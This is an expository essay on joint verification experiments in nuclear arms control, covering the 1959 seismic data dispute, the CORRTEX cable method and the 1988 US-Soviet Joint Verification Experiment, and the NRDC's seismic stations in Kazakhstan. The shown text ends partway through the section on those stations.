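# Joint verification experiments and trial periods for monitoring technology

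## What is a joint verification experiment, and why hold one?

In a joint verification experiment, the parties who may later rely on a monitoring method plan and carry out a test of it together. The best-known examples come from arms control. American and Soviet teams measured each other's nuclear explosions in 1988, and members of NATO and the Warsaw Pact flew trial observation flights before they concluded the Open Skies Treaty. The subject is current because the last treaty limiting American and Russian nuclear weapons has expired with nothing to replace it (Mayhew, Bernstein and colleagues, *Negotiating Nuclear Verification*, 2026), and because states have begun to consider agreements on artificial intelligence. According to *Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, Trager and colleagues, 2025), the political chances of such agreements can depend on whether each state can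 tell if the others comply.

Suppose two rival states agree in principle to stop building a certain long-range missile, but both will keep building a shorter-range one in the same factories. One state offers to install a scanner at the other's factory gate to examine whatever comes out. The second state worries that the scanner might misidentify a legal missile as a banned one. It also worries that the scanner might collect too much detail, revealing to its rival the design of missiles the treaty doesn't cover.

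The state with the scanner at its gate is the host, and the state that reads the scanner is the inspecting side. Monitoring means collecting evidence about what the host is doing, and verification means judging from that and any other evidence whether the host is keeping the agreement. *Coming to Terms with Security* (2003), a handbook from the United Nations Institute for Disarmament Research (UNIDIR), also treats monitoring as the way verifiers get their information. The scanner produces a missed violation if it fails to flag a banned missile and a false alarm if it flags a permitted one. In most treaties each state is both host and inspecting side. UNIDIR describes a rule of reciprocity, under which a state that wants deep access to its rival's sites must expect to grant the same, so any state that proposes a scanner has to consider having it at its own gate.

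### Transparency against security

Two rivals could save money by agreeing not to arm, yet such agreements are uncommon. In *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, the political scientists Coe and Vaynman (2019) attribute this to the worry about spying. The access that shows compliance, they argue, can also expose weaknesses, which the other side can exploit in a war or an arms race. Fear of secret cheating does not explain the rarity by itself, because a state can always open its territory until cheating would be obvious.

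In their model the host may secretly invest in new arms. Each attempt costs *k* and succeeds with probability λ. If it has not yet succeeded, the inspecting side notices it with probability τ, which rises as the host opens up. A deal saves the two sides a total value *S*, and *S* is also the most that the inspecting side can offer the host for behaving. The host stays honest only if

δ[λ + τ(1 − λ)]*S* ≥ δλ*G* − *k*

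where δ discounts the future and *G* is how much better off the host would be newly armed than caught and punished. The right side is the temptation to cheat. The left side is the reward the host stands to lose, multiplied by the chance that its cheating comes to light, either because the weapons appear or because monitoring picks up the attempt first.

In an invented example that ignores discounting, an attempt costs 1 and succeeds one time in ten, *S* is 10, and *G* is 60. Monitoring must then catch about 44 percent of attempts. If *G* rises to 100 because the weapon matters more, the figure becomes 89 percent. Coe and Vaynman call this minimum the transparency requirement. It never reaches 100 percent, and UNIDIR similarly notes that a system can deter cheats without catching all of them.

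There is also a maximum, the security requirement. The more the inspecting side learns, the better it would do in a conflict, and past some point it would rather use what it has learned than keep the deal. The host expects this, so it refuses that much access. A deal with inspections is possible only if the minimum is below the maximum. The model does not include false alarms, though Coe and Vaynman add in a note that frequent ones make a deal harder to sustain, since an honest host may be punished anyway.

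Iraq in the 1990s is their starkest case. The office that hid Iraq's weapons programs also guarded Saddam Hussein, so inspectors could not examine the programs without learning about his security. The talks on intermediate-range missiles in the 1980s went better. The United States first proposed inspections "anytime anywhere", then decided that it could not accept them at its own plants. In the second round it proposed access to a single production site, where a scanner at the factory gate would show whether a departing missile was of the banned type without revealing the technical details of the others. The two sides concluded the treaty after this proposal.

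Coe and Vaynman assume that both sides know all the quantities in the model. Real governments have to guess how many violations a method would catch and how much it would reveal. A trial lets them measure some of this before they commit. They need to look at both, because a better instrument does not automatically make a deal easier. Vaynman argued in *Better Monitoring and Better Spying* (2021) that better monitoring technology can also improve espionage.

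### What a trial can find out

A trial can test whether a method measures correctly, whether it reveals too much, and whether both sides' staff can carry out the procedure. West Germany addressed all three questions in an exercise on February 9, 1989, while diplomats were drafting a worldwide ban on chemical weapons. According to the country's report to the Conference on Disarmament (1989), government experts played a "fictitious" international inspectorate at a working chemical plant. The plant made short runs of one substance that the draft treaty would put under inspection, using equipment that also made about 30 other products.

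The firm's declared quantities matched what the inspectors found, within the technical margin of error, and laboratory analysis showed no trace of the chemicals in the draft's most restricted category. To protect its secrets, the firm covered the names of customers and suppliers, hid the temperatures and pressures of its process, and kept papers on quantities locked up at the plant. Five inspectors did the work in one day, but a preparatory visit 16 days earlier had already settled where they would go and what they would sample.

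However, the report describes no planted violation. The exercise showed that inspectors could confirm an honest declaration, which is easier than catching a false one. To estimate missed violations as well as false alarms, organizers need some cases in which they know a breach has taken place. The West Germans trusted the records they checked because a large chemical company's records interlock and are hard to falsify together, but they said this would not hold for smaller firms.

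Whether a method reveals too much is harder to settle permanently. If nobody extracts a secret during a trial, that is evidence only about the people who tried and the tools they had. In *Proving the Negative*, an essay on arms control and AI, Daley (2026) points out that a host must consider what a rival could later infer from stored data with better tools.

A trial also can't determine how much remaining doubt a government should accept. In early 1963, for example, neither Moscow nor Washington used seismology to set the number of yearly on-site inspections it proposed for policing a complete nuclear test ban. Daley recalls that Nikita Khrushchev was offering three and Washington wanted seven.

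### Kinds of trial

People use words like "test" and "trial" loosely for arrangements that differ a lot in who holds the instrument and what depends on the outcome.

| Kind of trial | Who controls the instrument | Who sees the data | What depends on the result |
|---|---|---|---|
| National test | The state that runs the test | That state, and others if it chooses to publish | Its own plans and negotiating position |
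| Demonstration to the other side | The side offering the method | The offering side, and its guests as far as it allows | Whether the guests drop an objection |
| Joint experiment | Both sides, under a plan they agree beforehand | Both sides, under agreed rules for sharing | Often, whether the method enters the agreement |
| Mock inspection | The people playing inspectors, within limits the host sets | The players and the organizers | Changes to rules and training; no finding of a real breach |
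| Trial period | Whoever would control it under the final arrangement | Whoever would see it under the final arrangement | Adjustments before the arrangement binds anyone |

The kinds overlap. The West German exercise, for example, was both a national test and a mock inspection. Exercises like it are cheap, and they are safe because no rival comes near the site. According to a paper from the Italian institute IAI, the national trial inspections helped prepare states for their future duties and supplied information for improving the draft treaty.

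In a demonstration, one country shows how its technology works while its rival watches. In a statement of March 14, 1986, now in the Reagan Library, President Ronald Reagan invited Soviet scientists to Nevada to examine CORRTEX. This American technique estimates the yield of an underground nuclear explosion (the energy it releases) from the spread of its shock wave. Reagan added that agreement on such a method would let him move forward on ratifying two treaties that limited explosions to 150 kilotons, equal to 150,000 tons of TNT.

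In a joint experiment, the rival also helps design the test. Both teams brought their own equipment to the 1988 explosions, according to the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *Lab-to-Lab* project, and the two governments had announced that they would write methods that proved accurate into the treaties. A year later they agreed to another such exercise, on chemical weapons, in an *Agreement Regarding A Bilateral Verification Experiment and Data Exchange* (1989).

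A trial period lasts longer than a joint experiment and more closely resembles monitoring under a treaty. The two governments provided for one in their *Agreement on Principles of Implementing Trial Verification and Stability Measures* (1989), which applied before they concluded their treaty on strategic weapons.

### Why one side's data may not persuade the other

A joint experiment is slower and more awkward to arrange than a national test, and it lets a rival's specialists get close to sensitive sites. If the physics is the same for everybody, one side could in principle do the work and hand over the results. The United States tried this in 1959, and the historian Barth's *Science and Politics in Early Nuclear Test Ban Negotiations* (1998) reconstructs what happened.

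In 1958, scientists from the Western and Soviet blocs met in Geneva and agreed that a network of stations could monitor a nuclear test ban. They had seismic records from only one underground explosion, an American test of 1.7 kilotons. That autumn the United States carried out Hardtack II, a series of 37 tests, and five of the underground ones produced significant seismic waves. American seismologists concluded from these five that small explosions were considerably harder to detect and identify than the scientists in Geneva had thought. Soviet diplomats refused for months to take the new data into account. When scientists from both sides met to discuss the data in November 1959, they disagreed about nearly everything.

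The Soviet side first objected that the Americans had used a somewhat different seismograph from the one specified at the Geneva meeting. The Americans replied that no existing seismograph met the specifications. The Soviet seismologist Yurii Riznichenko also wanted to exclude the readings from two Californian stations and everything recorded between 1,100 and 2,500 kilometers from the explosion because he considered them unreliable, which the Americans called distortion.

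The two sides fitted different lines to the remaining data. For an explosion of *Y* kilotons, the Americans put the seismic magnitude at 3.65 + log *Y*, and the Soviets put it at 4.2 + ⅔ log *Y*. The lines meet at about 45 kilotons, so the disagreement was mostly about small explosions. It mattered because the weaker an explosion's signal is, the more earthquakes it could be mistaken for. The Americans estimated that about 25,000 earthquakes a year were stronger than a one-kiloton explosion, while the final Soviet estimate was 3,000.

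Each side also suspected the other's motives. In *Telegram From Harold Brown to McCone* (1959), Brown, a physicist on the American delegation, wrote that the Soviets conceded points in private that they denied in the formal sessions. Brown was hardly neutral, since he also urged Washington in the telegram to resume testing. Barth found nothing in the official records to show that the Soviet scientists disbelieved their own arguments, but did find that every scientist's position matched his nationality, even though the Americans disagreed among themselves about whether a test ban was a good idea.

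Geology was also a reason for caution. Brown's telegram mentions preliminary calculations that the same explosion might give a signal several times weaker in granite than in the softer Nevada rock of the first test. Even accurate measurements at one country's test site might therefore not show what the instruments would record at the other's.

The quarrel was worse because both delegations knew the results by November 1959, and each could see which seismograph, stations and formula suited its government. Rivals who plan an experiment together can argue about these choices before anyone knows which side the results will favor. The Geneva specifications were a step toward joint planning, but one side then ran the tests alone and departed from them, which gave the other side an opportunity to object.

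Countries sometimes refuse joint measurements for reasons that have little to do with data. By 1986, CORRTEX had been used in about 100 American tests, according to an American official cited in the *Los Angeles Times* article *U.S. Offers New Plan on A-Tests*. In 1985, Reagan had invited Soviet experts to measure a Nevada explosion with any instruments they cared to bring, according to a statement of March 7, 1986, in the Reagan Library. The Soviet Union still declined. It had stopped its own testing and wanted the United States to do the same. It said that attending would amount to "blessing" the American tests, according to the *Los Angeles Times* article *U.S. Rejects Soviet Talks on Test Ban*.

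## What did the 1988 nuclear yield experiment measure and settle?

The Soviet Union declined Reagan's invitations to Nevada, leaving unresolved a dispute about the two treaties with the 150-kiloton limit, about ten times the yield of the Hiroshima bomb. The Threshold Test Ban Treaty, which both countries signed in July 1974, covers underground weapon tests. A companion treaty of 1976 covers explosions for civil purposes such as excavation. The United States had ratified neither, but both governments said they were keeping to the limit.

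Monitoring had little to do with the choice of a 150-kiloton limit. The American arms control agency had recommended 75 kilotons, as van der Vink and Paine recount in *The Politics of Verification* (1993). President Nixon proposed 100 in Moscow, but Secretary of State Kissinger raised the figure after learning overnight that the Secretary of Defense would accept no less than 150. Seismic stations outside the Soviet Union could have monitored any of the three limits. Because weapon designers can't predict a yield exactly, the treaties excuse one or two slight, unintended breaches a year.

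The Nixon and Ford administrations were content to check the limit with distant seismic stations, but from 1983 the Reagan administration pressed for CORRTEX, which requires the inspecting side to put a cable in the ground beside the bomb. The Soviet Union emphasized seismic methods, which would also work for verifying the complete test ban it wanted.

As a partial remedy, the 1974 treaty required each side to give the other the yields of two past explosions from each distinct testing area, so that seismologists could calibrate their instruments. But the exchange was due only on ratification, and senators were reluctant to ratify because they doubted that anyone could measure Soviet explosions well enough. The Office of Technology Assessment's *Seismic Verification of Nuclear Testing Treaties* (1988), a study for the US Congress, also pointed out that neither side could have checked the yields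 the other declared.

### Estimating yield from seismic waves

A seismologist first measures an explosion's magnitude and then converts it into a yield. The usual measurement uses P waves, which travel through the body of the Earth as sound travels through air and normally arrive first. The analyst reads off the largest swing of the ground in the first few seconds, *A*, in nanometers, and the length of one cycle of the wave, *T*, in seconds. The magnitude is

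*m*<sub>b</sub> = log(*A*/*T*) + *C*

where log is the logarithm to base 10 and *C* corrects for the distance between the explosion and the station. The analyst averages the result over many stations and converts it with a second formula:

*m*<sub>b</sub> = *a* + *b* log *Y*

Here *Y* is the yield in kilotons, *a* is the magnitude of a one-kiloton explosion, and *b* is how much the magnitude rises when the yield increases tenfold. Seismologists find *a* and *b* from past explosions of known yield, so the values hold only for places with similar geology.

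*The Seismic Signal Strength of Chemical Explosions* (Khalturin, Rautian and Richards, 1998) quotes published values of *a* and *b* for each country's main test site. For Semipalatinsk, in Soviet Kazakhstan, *a* is 4.45 and *b* is 0.75. For well-contained explosions below the water table in Nevada, *a* is 3.92 and *b* is 0.81.

Suppose stations record an explosion of magnitude 6.0. At Semipalatinsk, log *Y* would be (6.0 − 4.45)/0.75, or about 2.07, and the yield would be about 117 kilotons. In Nevada, log *Y* would be (6.0 − 3.92)/0.81, or about 2.57, and the yield would be about 370 kilotons. The same magnitude therefore indicates a legal test at Semipalatinsk but a test at more than twice the limit in Nevada.

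The difference comes from the rock far below the sites. According to the Office of Technology Assessment, the rock deep under Nevada is unusually hot, perhaps partly molten, and absorbs much of the seismic energy. The Soviet site stands on old, cold, solid rock that transmits the waves strongly. American analysts had based their conversion formula on tests in Nevada and French tests in the Sahara, so they had to subtract a correction before applying it to Soviet explosions. They had known since the 1960s that they needed one. The formula gave 300 kilotons for an 80-kiloton American explosion under an Alaskan island in 1965.

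They disagreed about how large the correction should be. In 1977 the scientific panel of the Air Force center that monitored Soviet tests accepted that a correction was necessary, but recommended only about half of what the seismic data suggested, because it did not want to underestimate any Soviet explosion. The government's coefficients are secret, but using the published ones, a Soviet explosion of exactly 150 kilotons would have a magnitude of about 6.08. The Nevada line would convert that to roughly 470 kilotons with no correction, and about 265 with half the correction. Van der Vink and Paine blame the low correction for the American government's repeated charges between 1981 and 1990 that the Soviet Union had probably broken the limit.

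Even with the right correction, seismic estimates scatter. American officials described their accuracy as "a factor of two", meaning that 95 out of 100 estimates of a 150-kiloton explosion would fall between 75 and 300 kilotons. Seismologists can reduce the scatter by also measuring other kinds of wave, such as surface waves and Lg waves, which travel through the Earth's crust. If *n* methods each have an error factor *K*, and their errors are independent, the combined factor is *K* raised to the power 1/√*n*. Two methods with a factor of 2 give a combined factor of 1.6, and three give 1.5. Averaging does not remove an error that comes from the test site itself, which can be corrected only by measuring the yield of at least one explosion there in another way.

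### Estimating yield from a crushed cable

CORRTEX measures the shock wave within a few tens of meters of the bomb, in the first few thousandths of a second after detonation. The pressure there is so great that the rock behaves like a fluid, which is why physicists call the method hydrodynamic. A larger explosion drives a faster shock wave. Lamb (1988), in *Monitoring Yields of Underground Nuclear Tests Using Hydrodynamic Methods*, explains how yield is calculated from the CORRTEX measurements.

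The testing state lowers its bomb down one shaft, the emplacement hole. Under Washington's proposed monitoring arrangement, a crew drills a second, slightly deeper shaft about ten meters away, the satellite hole, and lowers an electrical cable into it. A recorder on the surface sends pulses down the cable and times their return. When the bomb explodes, the shock wave first crushes the cable at about the depth of the bomb, then higher and higher up as the wave spreads. Each new pulse bounces back from the highest crushed point, so it returns a little sooner than the last.

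The recorder can send a pulse every ten millionths of a second. The pulses travel at about 200,000 kilometers per second, and the timing is good enough to locate the crushed point to about five centimeters. The analyst then has to work out how far the shock wave has traveled from the bomb. If the cable hangs vertically at a sideways distance *d* from the bomb, the radius of the shock wave is

*R* = √[*d*² + (*L*₀ − *L*)²]

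where *L*₀ is the length of cable from the surface to the first point crushed and *L* is the length still intact. A formula from Los Alamos, one of the American weapons laboratories, relates the radius to the yield:

*R* = 6.29 *W*<sup>1/3</sup> (*t*/*W*<sup>1/3</sup>)<sup>0.475</sup>

with *R* in meters, *t* in milliseconds since the explosion, and *W* the yield in kilotons. After one millisecond, a 100-kiloton explosion should have a shock wave with a radius of 14.1 meters, and a 150-kiloton explosion one of 15.1 meters. A mistake of one meter in locating the cable can therefore change the answer by about 50 kilotons, as Lamb also finds. The crew has to survey both shafts precisely. If the cable wanders from side to side in its hole, the shock wave crushes more of it than a straight cable would lose, and the estimate comes out too high.

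The Los Alamos formula is a fit to past data, mostly from Nevada. It works because, in the kinds of rock where the United States had tested, the radius hardly depends on the type of rock during a short interval, from about 0.5 to 2.7 milliseconds for a 150-kiloton explosion. Nobody fully understood why, and Lamb warns that other rocks behave very differently. The yield estimate also depends on the interval chosen. Van der Vink and Paine report that, for a 62-kiloton American test in granite, the formula gives an average of 110 kilotons over a wide stretch of the data and 60 over a narrower one. Lamb found that, for a small test in loose sediment, the formula gave only about 60 percent of the true yield even in the recommended interval.

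The bomb's container can also distort the shock wave. If the device sits at one end of a long canister, energy rushes to the other end, and the apparent yield can change by a factor of three or four. Unlike a state measuring its own test, an inspecting side doesn't know how the bomb was packed, so it needs the host to limit the canister's design and let foreigners watch the canister being lowered into the hole.

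Supporters of CORRTEX called it a "direct" measurement, unlike seismology. Lamb rejects the distinction, as do van der Vink and Paine, because both methods infer the yield from the motion of rock. The cable does have an advantage, because its signal travels only a few meters and so is not affected by hot or cold rock deep under the site.

### How much accuracy was enough?

The table shows, in kilotons, the difference in accuracy that the two governments were arguing about, using the error factors that officials and seismologists gave in the late 1980s. The last column gives how large an explosion could be and still have a one-in-four chance of being measured at 150 kilotons or less.

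| Method | Error factor (95 percent) | Likely readings for a true 150 kilotons | Yield with one chance in four of appearing legal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distant seismic stations, official figure | 2 | 75–300 | 190 |
| Best seismic methods, Soviet site not calibrated | 1.5 | 100–225 | 172 |
| Best seismic methods, Soviet site calibrated | 1.3 | 115–195 | 164 |
| CORRTEX at the Soviet site | 1.3 | 115–195 | 164 |

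The second and third rows support the case for seismology. The Office of Technology Assessment concluded in May 1988 that most seismologists could already estimate yields to better than a factor of two by combining several kinds of seismic wave, and that calibration would make their estimates as accurate as CORRTEX's. Seismic stations could also be used to monitor for small or secret explosions, which CORRTEX could not do because it requires the testing state to announce the explosion and let a foreign crew prepare for weeks beforehand.

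The record also did not show Soviet cheating. Depending on the estimation method, about 10 of more than 200 Soviet tests had central estimates above 150 kilotons, as did about the same number of American tests when analyzed the same way. Random error would produce this result if both countries tested up to the limit. Livermore, an American weapons laboratory with no obvious motive to excuse the Soviet Union, had reached a similar conclusion about Soviet compliance from its own statistical study.

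The administration replied that even occasional violations could be valuable. Robert Barker, who led the American delegation in the formal test-limitation talks, told the Senate in 1987 that most Soviet intercontinental missiles now carried warheads of about 500 kilotons, so an illegal test of 300 to 450 kilotons would be militarily significant. Barker also said the factor of two meant that a test measured at 150 kilotons might really be 300. That is possible, but a 300-kiloton test would have only one chance in 40 of registering at 150 or less, and the chance of two such tests both doing so would be one in 1,600. A 300-kiloton test would also be as likely to look like 600 kilotons as 150.

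Barker's better argument was that seismologists had no hard data from Soviet ground. Their confidence depended on extrapolating from explosions elsewhere, and no foreigner had ever measured the yield of a Soviet test on site. But the administration did little to obtain the seismic data it said were missing. It turned down a proposal by members of Congress to put 12 American stations inside the Soviet Union, and in June 1988 it told a House committee that comparing such stations with CORRTEX "would serve no practical purpose".

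The scientists on the seismic side were a fairly small circle. Van der Vink directed the Office of Technology Assessment's study, Lamb worked on it as a contractor, and the seismologist Lynn Sykes, who later estimated the yield of the Soviet explosion, sat on its advisory panel. Paine worked for the Natural Resources Defense Council, a private group that had set up its own seismic stations near the Soviet test site. Their agreement is weaker evidence than four independent assessments would be, although the advisory panel also included people from Livermore and Los Alamos.

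Van der Vink and Paine argue that the administration wanted to delay a complete test ban and used verification as a pretext. They quote Frank Gaffney, who had just left a senior Pentagon post and wrote in 1988 that some officials saw CORRTEX's limitations as virtues. His account is good evidence about some officials' motives, but it does not show that CORRTEX measured badly. Lamb raises a more technical doubt because the administration never explained why monitoring a 150-kiloton limit required a factor of 1.3. By the table's measure, switching from the official seismic figure to CORRTEX lowers the one-in-four point from 190 kilotons to 164.

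### Planning the experiment

The two governments began low-level talks on testing in the summer of 1986. In April 1987 the Soviet Union, which had resumed its own tests in February, suggested experiments at both countries' sites to compare CORRTEX and seismology. It proposed that each side supply the bomb for the explosion at the other's site. The visitors would then know from the bomb's design roughly what yield to expect, and could judge both methods against it. But each country would have had to hand a bomb to its rival without revealing the design.

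Full negotiations opened in Geneva in November 1987, and Reagan and Gorbachev approved the Joint Verification Experiment at their Washington summit in December. In January 1988, 20 testing experts from each country visited the other's test site to learn how explosions were prepared there. Secretary of State Shultz and Foreign Minister Shevardnadze signed the detailed agreement, which ran to 105 single-spaced pages with its annex, at the Moscow summit at the end of May 1988.

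Under the agreement, each country exploded its own device, with a yield between 100 and 150 kilotons, on its own territory. Both sides could put cables in the emplacement hole and in a satellite hole at each explosion. They could also use recordings from their own national networks and from five designated seismic stations on each side, all thousands of kilometers from the explosion.

On June 28 the two sides exchanged data on five earlier large tests each to help calibrate the seismic readings. The data included the yields, the geology and the recordings from the designated stations. The 1974 treaty had promised such an exchange only after ratification, but the negotiators avoided that requirement by making the exchange part of an experiment.

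Each host used its own bomb, so the visitors had no independent knowledge of the yield. The two sides therefore agreed to treat the hydrodynamic estimate from the cable in the emplacement hole as the true yield for the experiment. This common reference favored CORRTEX, because it meant judging a reading from the satellite hole against another reading of the same kind. The comparison would not reveal an error in the hydrodynamic method that affected both cables.

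Both sides also had to keep their weapon designs secret. Radiochemistry, which determines yield from the products of the nuclear reactions, is more informative than either method in the experiment, but it can reveal how a bomb was built and how well it worked, so negotiators do not usually consider it for monitoring a treaty. CORRTEX poses a smaller risk of the same kind because its cable and electronics can pick up the burst of radio energy from an explosion. The recorder needs the burst only to mark the moment of detonation, but a detailed record of it would reveal sensitive facts about the nuclear device. American engineers had designed the recorder not to collect that detail. Lamb notes that the United States could demand the same of Soviet equipment, and that a host could require visitors to enclose their recorders in metal cages that block radio signals.

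Limiting what foreign specialists could see was harder than screening off the radio burst. Preparing the shafts and lowering the bomb takes eight to ten weeks, and visitors can observe a great deal in that time. They also have to inspect the outside of the canister to check that it won't distort the shock wave. American weapons laboratories studied the problem and concluded that they could accept Soviet visitors and the limits on canister size for the tests they planned over the next few years. A photograph in the James Martin Center's *Joint Verification Experiment* shows Soviet and American specialists beside the test container at Semipalatinsk shortly before it went down the hole.

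During the preparations, Soviet engineers said they couldn't drill two shafts to the required depth, probably about 650 meters, while keeping them as close together as the Americans wanted. The United States therefore flew a drilling rig and crew to Kazakhstan in seven large C-5 transport aircraft. Routine monitoring would have needed either the same help or better Soviet drills.

### The two explosions

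The first explosion, code-named Kearsarge, took place in Nevada on August 17, 1988. Soviet specialists recorded it with cables in both shafts, and the Soviet seismic network recorded it from a distance. The Americans made their own hydrodynamic measurements. The two sides exchanged data in Geneva on August 30.

The second explosion followed on September 14 at Shagan River, the part of the Semipalatinsk site where the Soviet Union held its largest tests. This time the Americans were the visitors, and they ran CORRTEX cables down both shafts. They chose not to set up seismic instruments near the site because their government wanted to promote the hydrodynamic method. The experiment therefore compared on-site CORRTEX measurements with mostly long-range seismic ones, without the nearby stations that the Office of Technology Assessment expected to improve seismic estimates.

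The American government went into the experiment favoring CORRTEX. On the day of Kearsarge, the White House said it hoped to give the Soviet Union the information it needed to accept routine American use of CORRTEX. On the day of the second explosion, the White House was already saying that it believed the two experiments had shown CORRTEX to be effective and nonintrusive. Both statements are in the Reagan Library.

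The yields reached the public mostly through the press. Van der Vink and Paine take the Kearsarge readings from the *Washington Post* and the Soviet news agency TASS. *Yields of Underground Nuclear Explosions at Azgir and Shagan River, USSR* (Sykes 1991) repeats the on-site figures for Shagan River from the *New York Times* and adds that the official data on both explosions were still secret. The table's ranges come from multiplying and dividing each estimate by the error factor that the method's advocates gave. The range for the Soviet cable assumes the same factor as for CORRTEX.

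| Explosion | Method | Estimate (kilotons) | Error factor | Range (kilotons) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kearsarge | American CORRTEX, lower reading | 155 | 1.15 | 135–178 |
| Kearsarge | American CORRTEX, higher reading | 163 | 1.15 | 142–187 |
| Kearsarge | Distant seismic stations | 140 | 1.3 | 108–182 |
| Shagan River | American CORRTEX | 115 | 1.3 | 88–150 |
| Shagan River | Soviet hydrodynamic method | 122 | 1.3 | 94–159 |
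| Shagan River | P waves and surface waves combined | 113 | 1.5 | 75–170 |

The Kearsarge test embarrassed the United States because both CORRTEX readings were above the legal limit. The Americans had planned a yield of about 140 kilotons, and both countries' seismic networks reportedly agreed with that figure. TASS reported that the American instrument had registered an American "violation". If the yield really was 140 kilotons, Washington's preferred method had wrongly indicated a violation at the test site where the United States knew the rock best.

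The State Department had claimed that CORRTEX was accurate to within 15 percent in Nevada. At that accuracy, Lamb calculates, there was about a one in 300 chance that one reading of a 140-kiloton explosion would exceed 150 kilotons and the other 160. The true chance was probably higher. Lamb treats the readings as independent, but both cables measured the same shock wave, and a distortion in the wave could have raised both. Lamb also assumes that the bomb performed as planned, which the Department of Energy reportedly decided to check with a radiochemical estimate. Under the looser factor of 1.3 that the administration claimed for Soviet sites, both readings were consistent with 140 kilotons.

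The American negotiator, Paul Robinson, said that the yield was clearly below the limit and that neither government had a problem with it. This was a reasonable way to treat a reading slightly over the limit, since any method will produce some such readings when countries test close to it. The Office of Technology Assessment had made the same allowance for the Soviet Union, but the administration had refused to when it spoke of likely violations.

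The results from Shagan River agreed better. The American and Soviet on-site estimates differed by only 6 percent. Sykes and Ekstrom (1989), in *Comparison of Seismic and Hydrodynamic Yield Determinations*, calculated 113 kilotons from P waves and surface waves together, close to both on-site figures. Surface waves alone gave at most 145 kilotons. Because Sykes and Ekstrom used calibration curves they had already derived, and did not fit them to the on-site yields, the agreement is a real success for seismology and suggests that its correction for the Soviet site was about right.

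One explosion can't establish a method's error factor, though. A method accurate only to within a factor of two would still give an estimate within 10 percent of the true yield about one time in five. The two countries would have needed many more explosions with independently measured yields to distinguish an error factor of 1.3 from one of 1.5.

### What the experiment settled

For seismologists, the experiment's most useful result was a Soviet explosion whose yield outsiders had measured on site. Until then, there had been very little public data for calibrating yield estimates at Shagan River. Ringdal and Marshall, in *Yield determination of Soviet underground nuclear explosions* (1989), used a single explosion from 1965 that had left a crater. They took its yield to be 111 kilotons, based on published descriptions of the crater and the depth of the bomb.

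Even a perfect measurement at Shagan River would not have calibrated the whole area. Ringdal and Marshall found that the difference between the P-wave and Lg-wave magnitudes of the site's explosions shifted by about 0.15 between the southwest and the northeast. At the slope given earlier for Semipalatinsk, that shift changes a yield estimate by almost 60 percent. When Soviet scientists published the yields of some older tests, Ringdal (1989) found nearly the same shift, 0.13, between one explosion in each part. A joint experiment at one spot can therefore give false confidence about a place a short distance away, unless analysts have other data to map the differences.

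The newly published yields also strengthened the case for seismology. Van der Vink and Paine report that for four Soviet explosions, estimates from Lg waves recorded in Norway matched the announced yields to within a factor of 1.3. The sample was small, and the Soviet Union supplied the yields itself. But Sykes found them consistent with a conversion line drawn from explosions in other parts of the world, so they were unlikely to be seriously wrong.

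According to van der Vink and Paine, the American government refused to release the yields of the experiment's Soviet explosion and the five earlier Soviet tests, even though the Soviet Union had permitted their release. Negotiators could therefore use the results, while outside scientists went on arguing from newspaper reports. In February 1990 the American government's annual report on Soviet compliance dropped the phrase "likely violation" and said only that past evidence had suggested some tests exceeded the limit.

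The experiment did not show whether either method would detect cheating. Both hosts had announced their explosions and agreed to keep them under the 150-kiloton limit, and both cooperated with the visitors throughout. Neither exceeded the limit or packed a device to distort the cable measurement. Lamb called for more research on deliberate deception, because the two countries might one day have to use the method when they were on bad terms.

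The teams did learn how to carry out an inspection together. They moved heavy equipment into a closed military site, agreed on where to drill and what visitors could see, and obtained readings without a serious quarrel. According to the James Martin Center's *Joint Verification Experiment*, Viktor Mikhailov, who led the Soviet technical team in Nevada, later valued the monitoring procedures less than the chance to get to know American nuclear physicists. Participants tend to remember successful projects warmly, but the negotiators went on to write rules that depended on such visits.

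The two governments left the treaty's text unchanged and put the rules in a new protocol, which Presidents Bush and Gorbachev signed in June 1990. It allowed each country to make hydrodynamic measurements at the other's test site whenever the planned yield exceeded 50 kilotons, the threshold the United States had proposed before the experiment. The protocol also provided for seismic measurements of those tests from designated stations inside the testing country, and for on-site inspection when the planned yield exceeded 35 kilotons. Each government thus got the method it had argued for without having to concede that the other's was better.

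The Senate approved the two treaties unanimously on September 25, 1990, though it is unclear how much the experiment contributed to the vote. The Soviet Union held its last nuclear test on October 24, 1990, so American crews never used CORRTEX routinely at a Soviet site.

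## Can testing begin before governments agree on a treaty?

Testing can clearly begin before a treaty exists. In the summer of 1986, a private American group had seismometers running in Soviet Kazakhstan 48 days after it first proposed the idea to Soviet scientists, while the official experiment of 1988 took two years to arrange. In 1989, the same private group held a radiation detector over a Soviet nuclear warhead. It is less clear how much an early test can measure when a government controls the site, or whether anyone in power has to act on the results.

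### Seismic stations around two test sites

The Natural Resources Defense Council (NRDC) was an environmental organization that did no seismology of its own. In May 1986 one of its physicists, Thomas Cochran, proposed at a workshop in Moscow that American and Soviet scientists jointly run three seismic stations around each country's main nuclear test site. Yevgeny Velikhov, a vice president of the Soviet Academy of Sciences who advised Mikhail Gorbachev, won his government's approval within a week. Cochran (1987) recalls in *The NRDC/Soviet Academy of Sciences Joint Nuclear Test Ban Verification Project* that NRDC then raised about $1 million in three weeks and got an export license in little more than a week.

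The first station opened on July 9 at Karkaralinsk, and two more followed by the end of August. The three formed a triangle about 200 kilometers from the test site at Semipalatinsk. The teams began with portable seismometers. In 1987 they installed better ones in granite, in boreholes up to 100 meters deep, where there is less surface noise. The new instruments took 250 readings a second, according to *A New U.S.-U.S.S.R. Seismological Program* (Berger, Brune and colleagues, 1987).

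The fast sampling was meant to catch high-frequency waves, which help to distinguish an explosion from an earthquake but fade more quickly with distance. Three American seismologists had argued in 1986 that 40 high-frequency stations, 25 of them inside the Soviet Union, could monitor a ban on tests above one kiloton, even if the Soviet Union muffled its explosions by setting them off in large underground cavities. Their estimate assumed that Soviet rock carried high-frequency waves a long way, which American seismologists had never been able to check near Semipalatinsk. One of the three, Charles Archambeau, chaired the project's science committee, so the project was partly testing his theory.

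The Soviet military would not let the stations record its nuclear tests. After the Soviet pause in testing ended in February 1987, an officer flew to each station a few days before an explosion and had the instruments sealed. The Americans then had trouble returning to restart them, and for the first two months the stations were off about half the time. The network therefore could not measure the explosions that Washington was complaining about. Cochran replied that the network's main purpose was to show that stations could detect unannounced tests. The sealing procedure also gave NRDC advance notice of Soviet tests, which the Soviet Union had not previously announced.

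The stations could still help with the dispute over yields, because they could record American explosions in Nevada. A seismic wave traveling along a given path loses the same share of its strength in either direction. The American government knew the yields of its Nevada tests, so recordings of them in Kazakhstan would indicate how much the rock under the Soviet site weakened waves going the other way.

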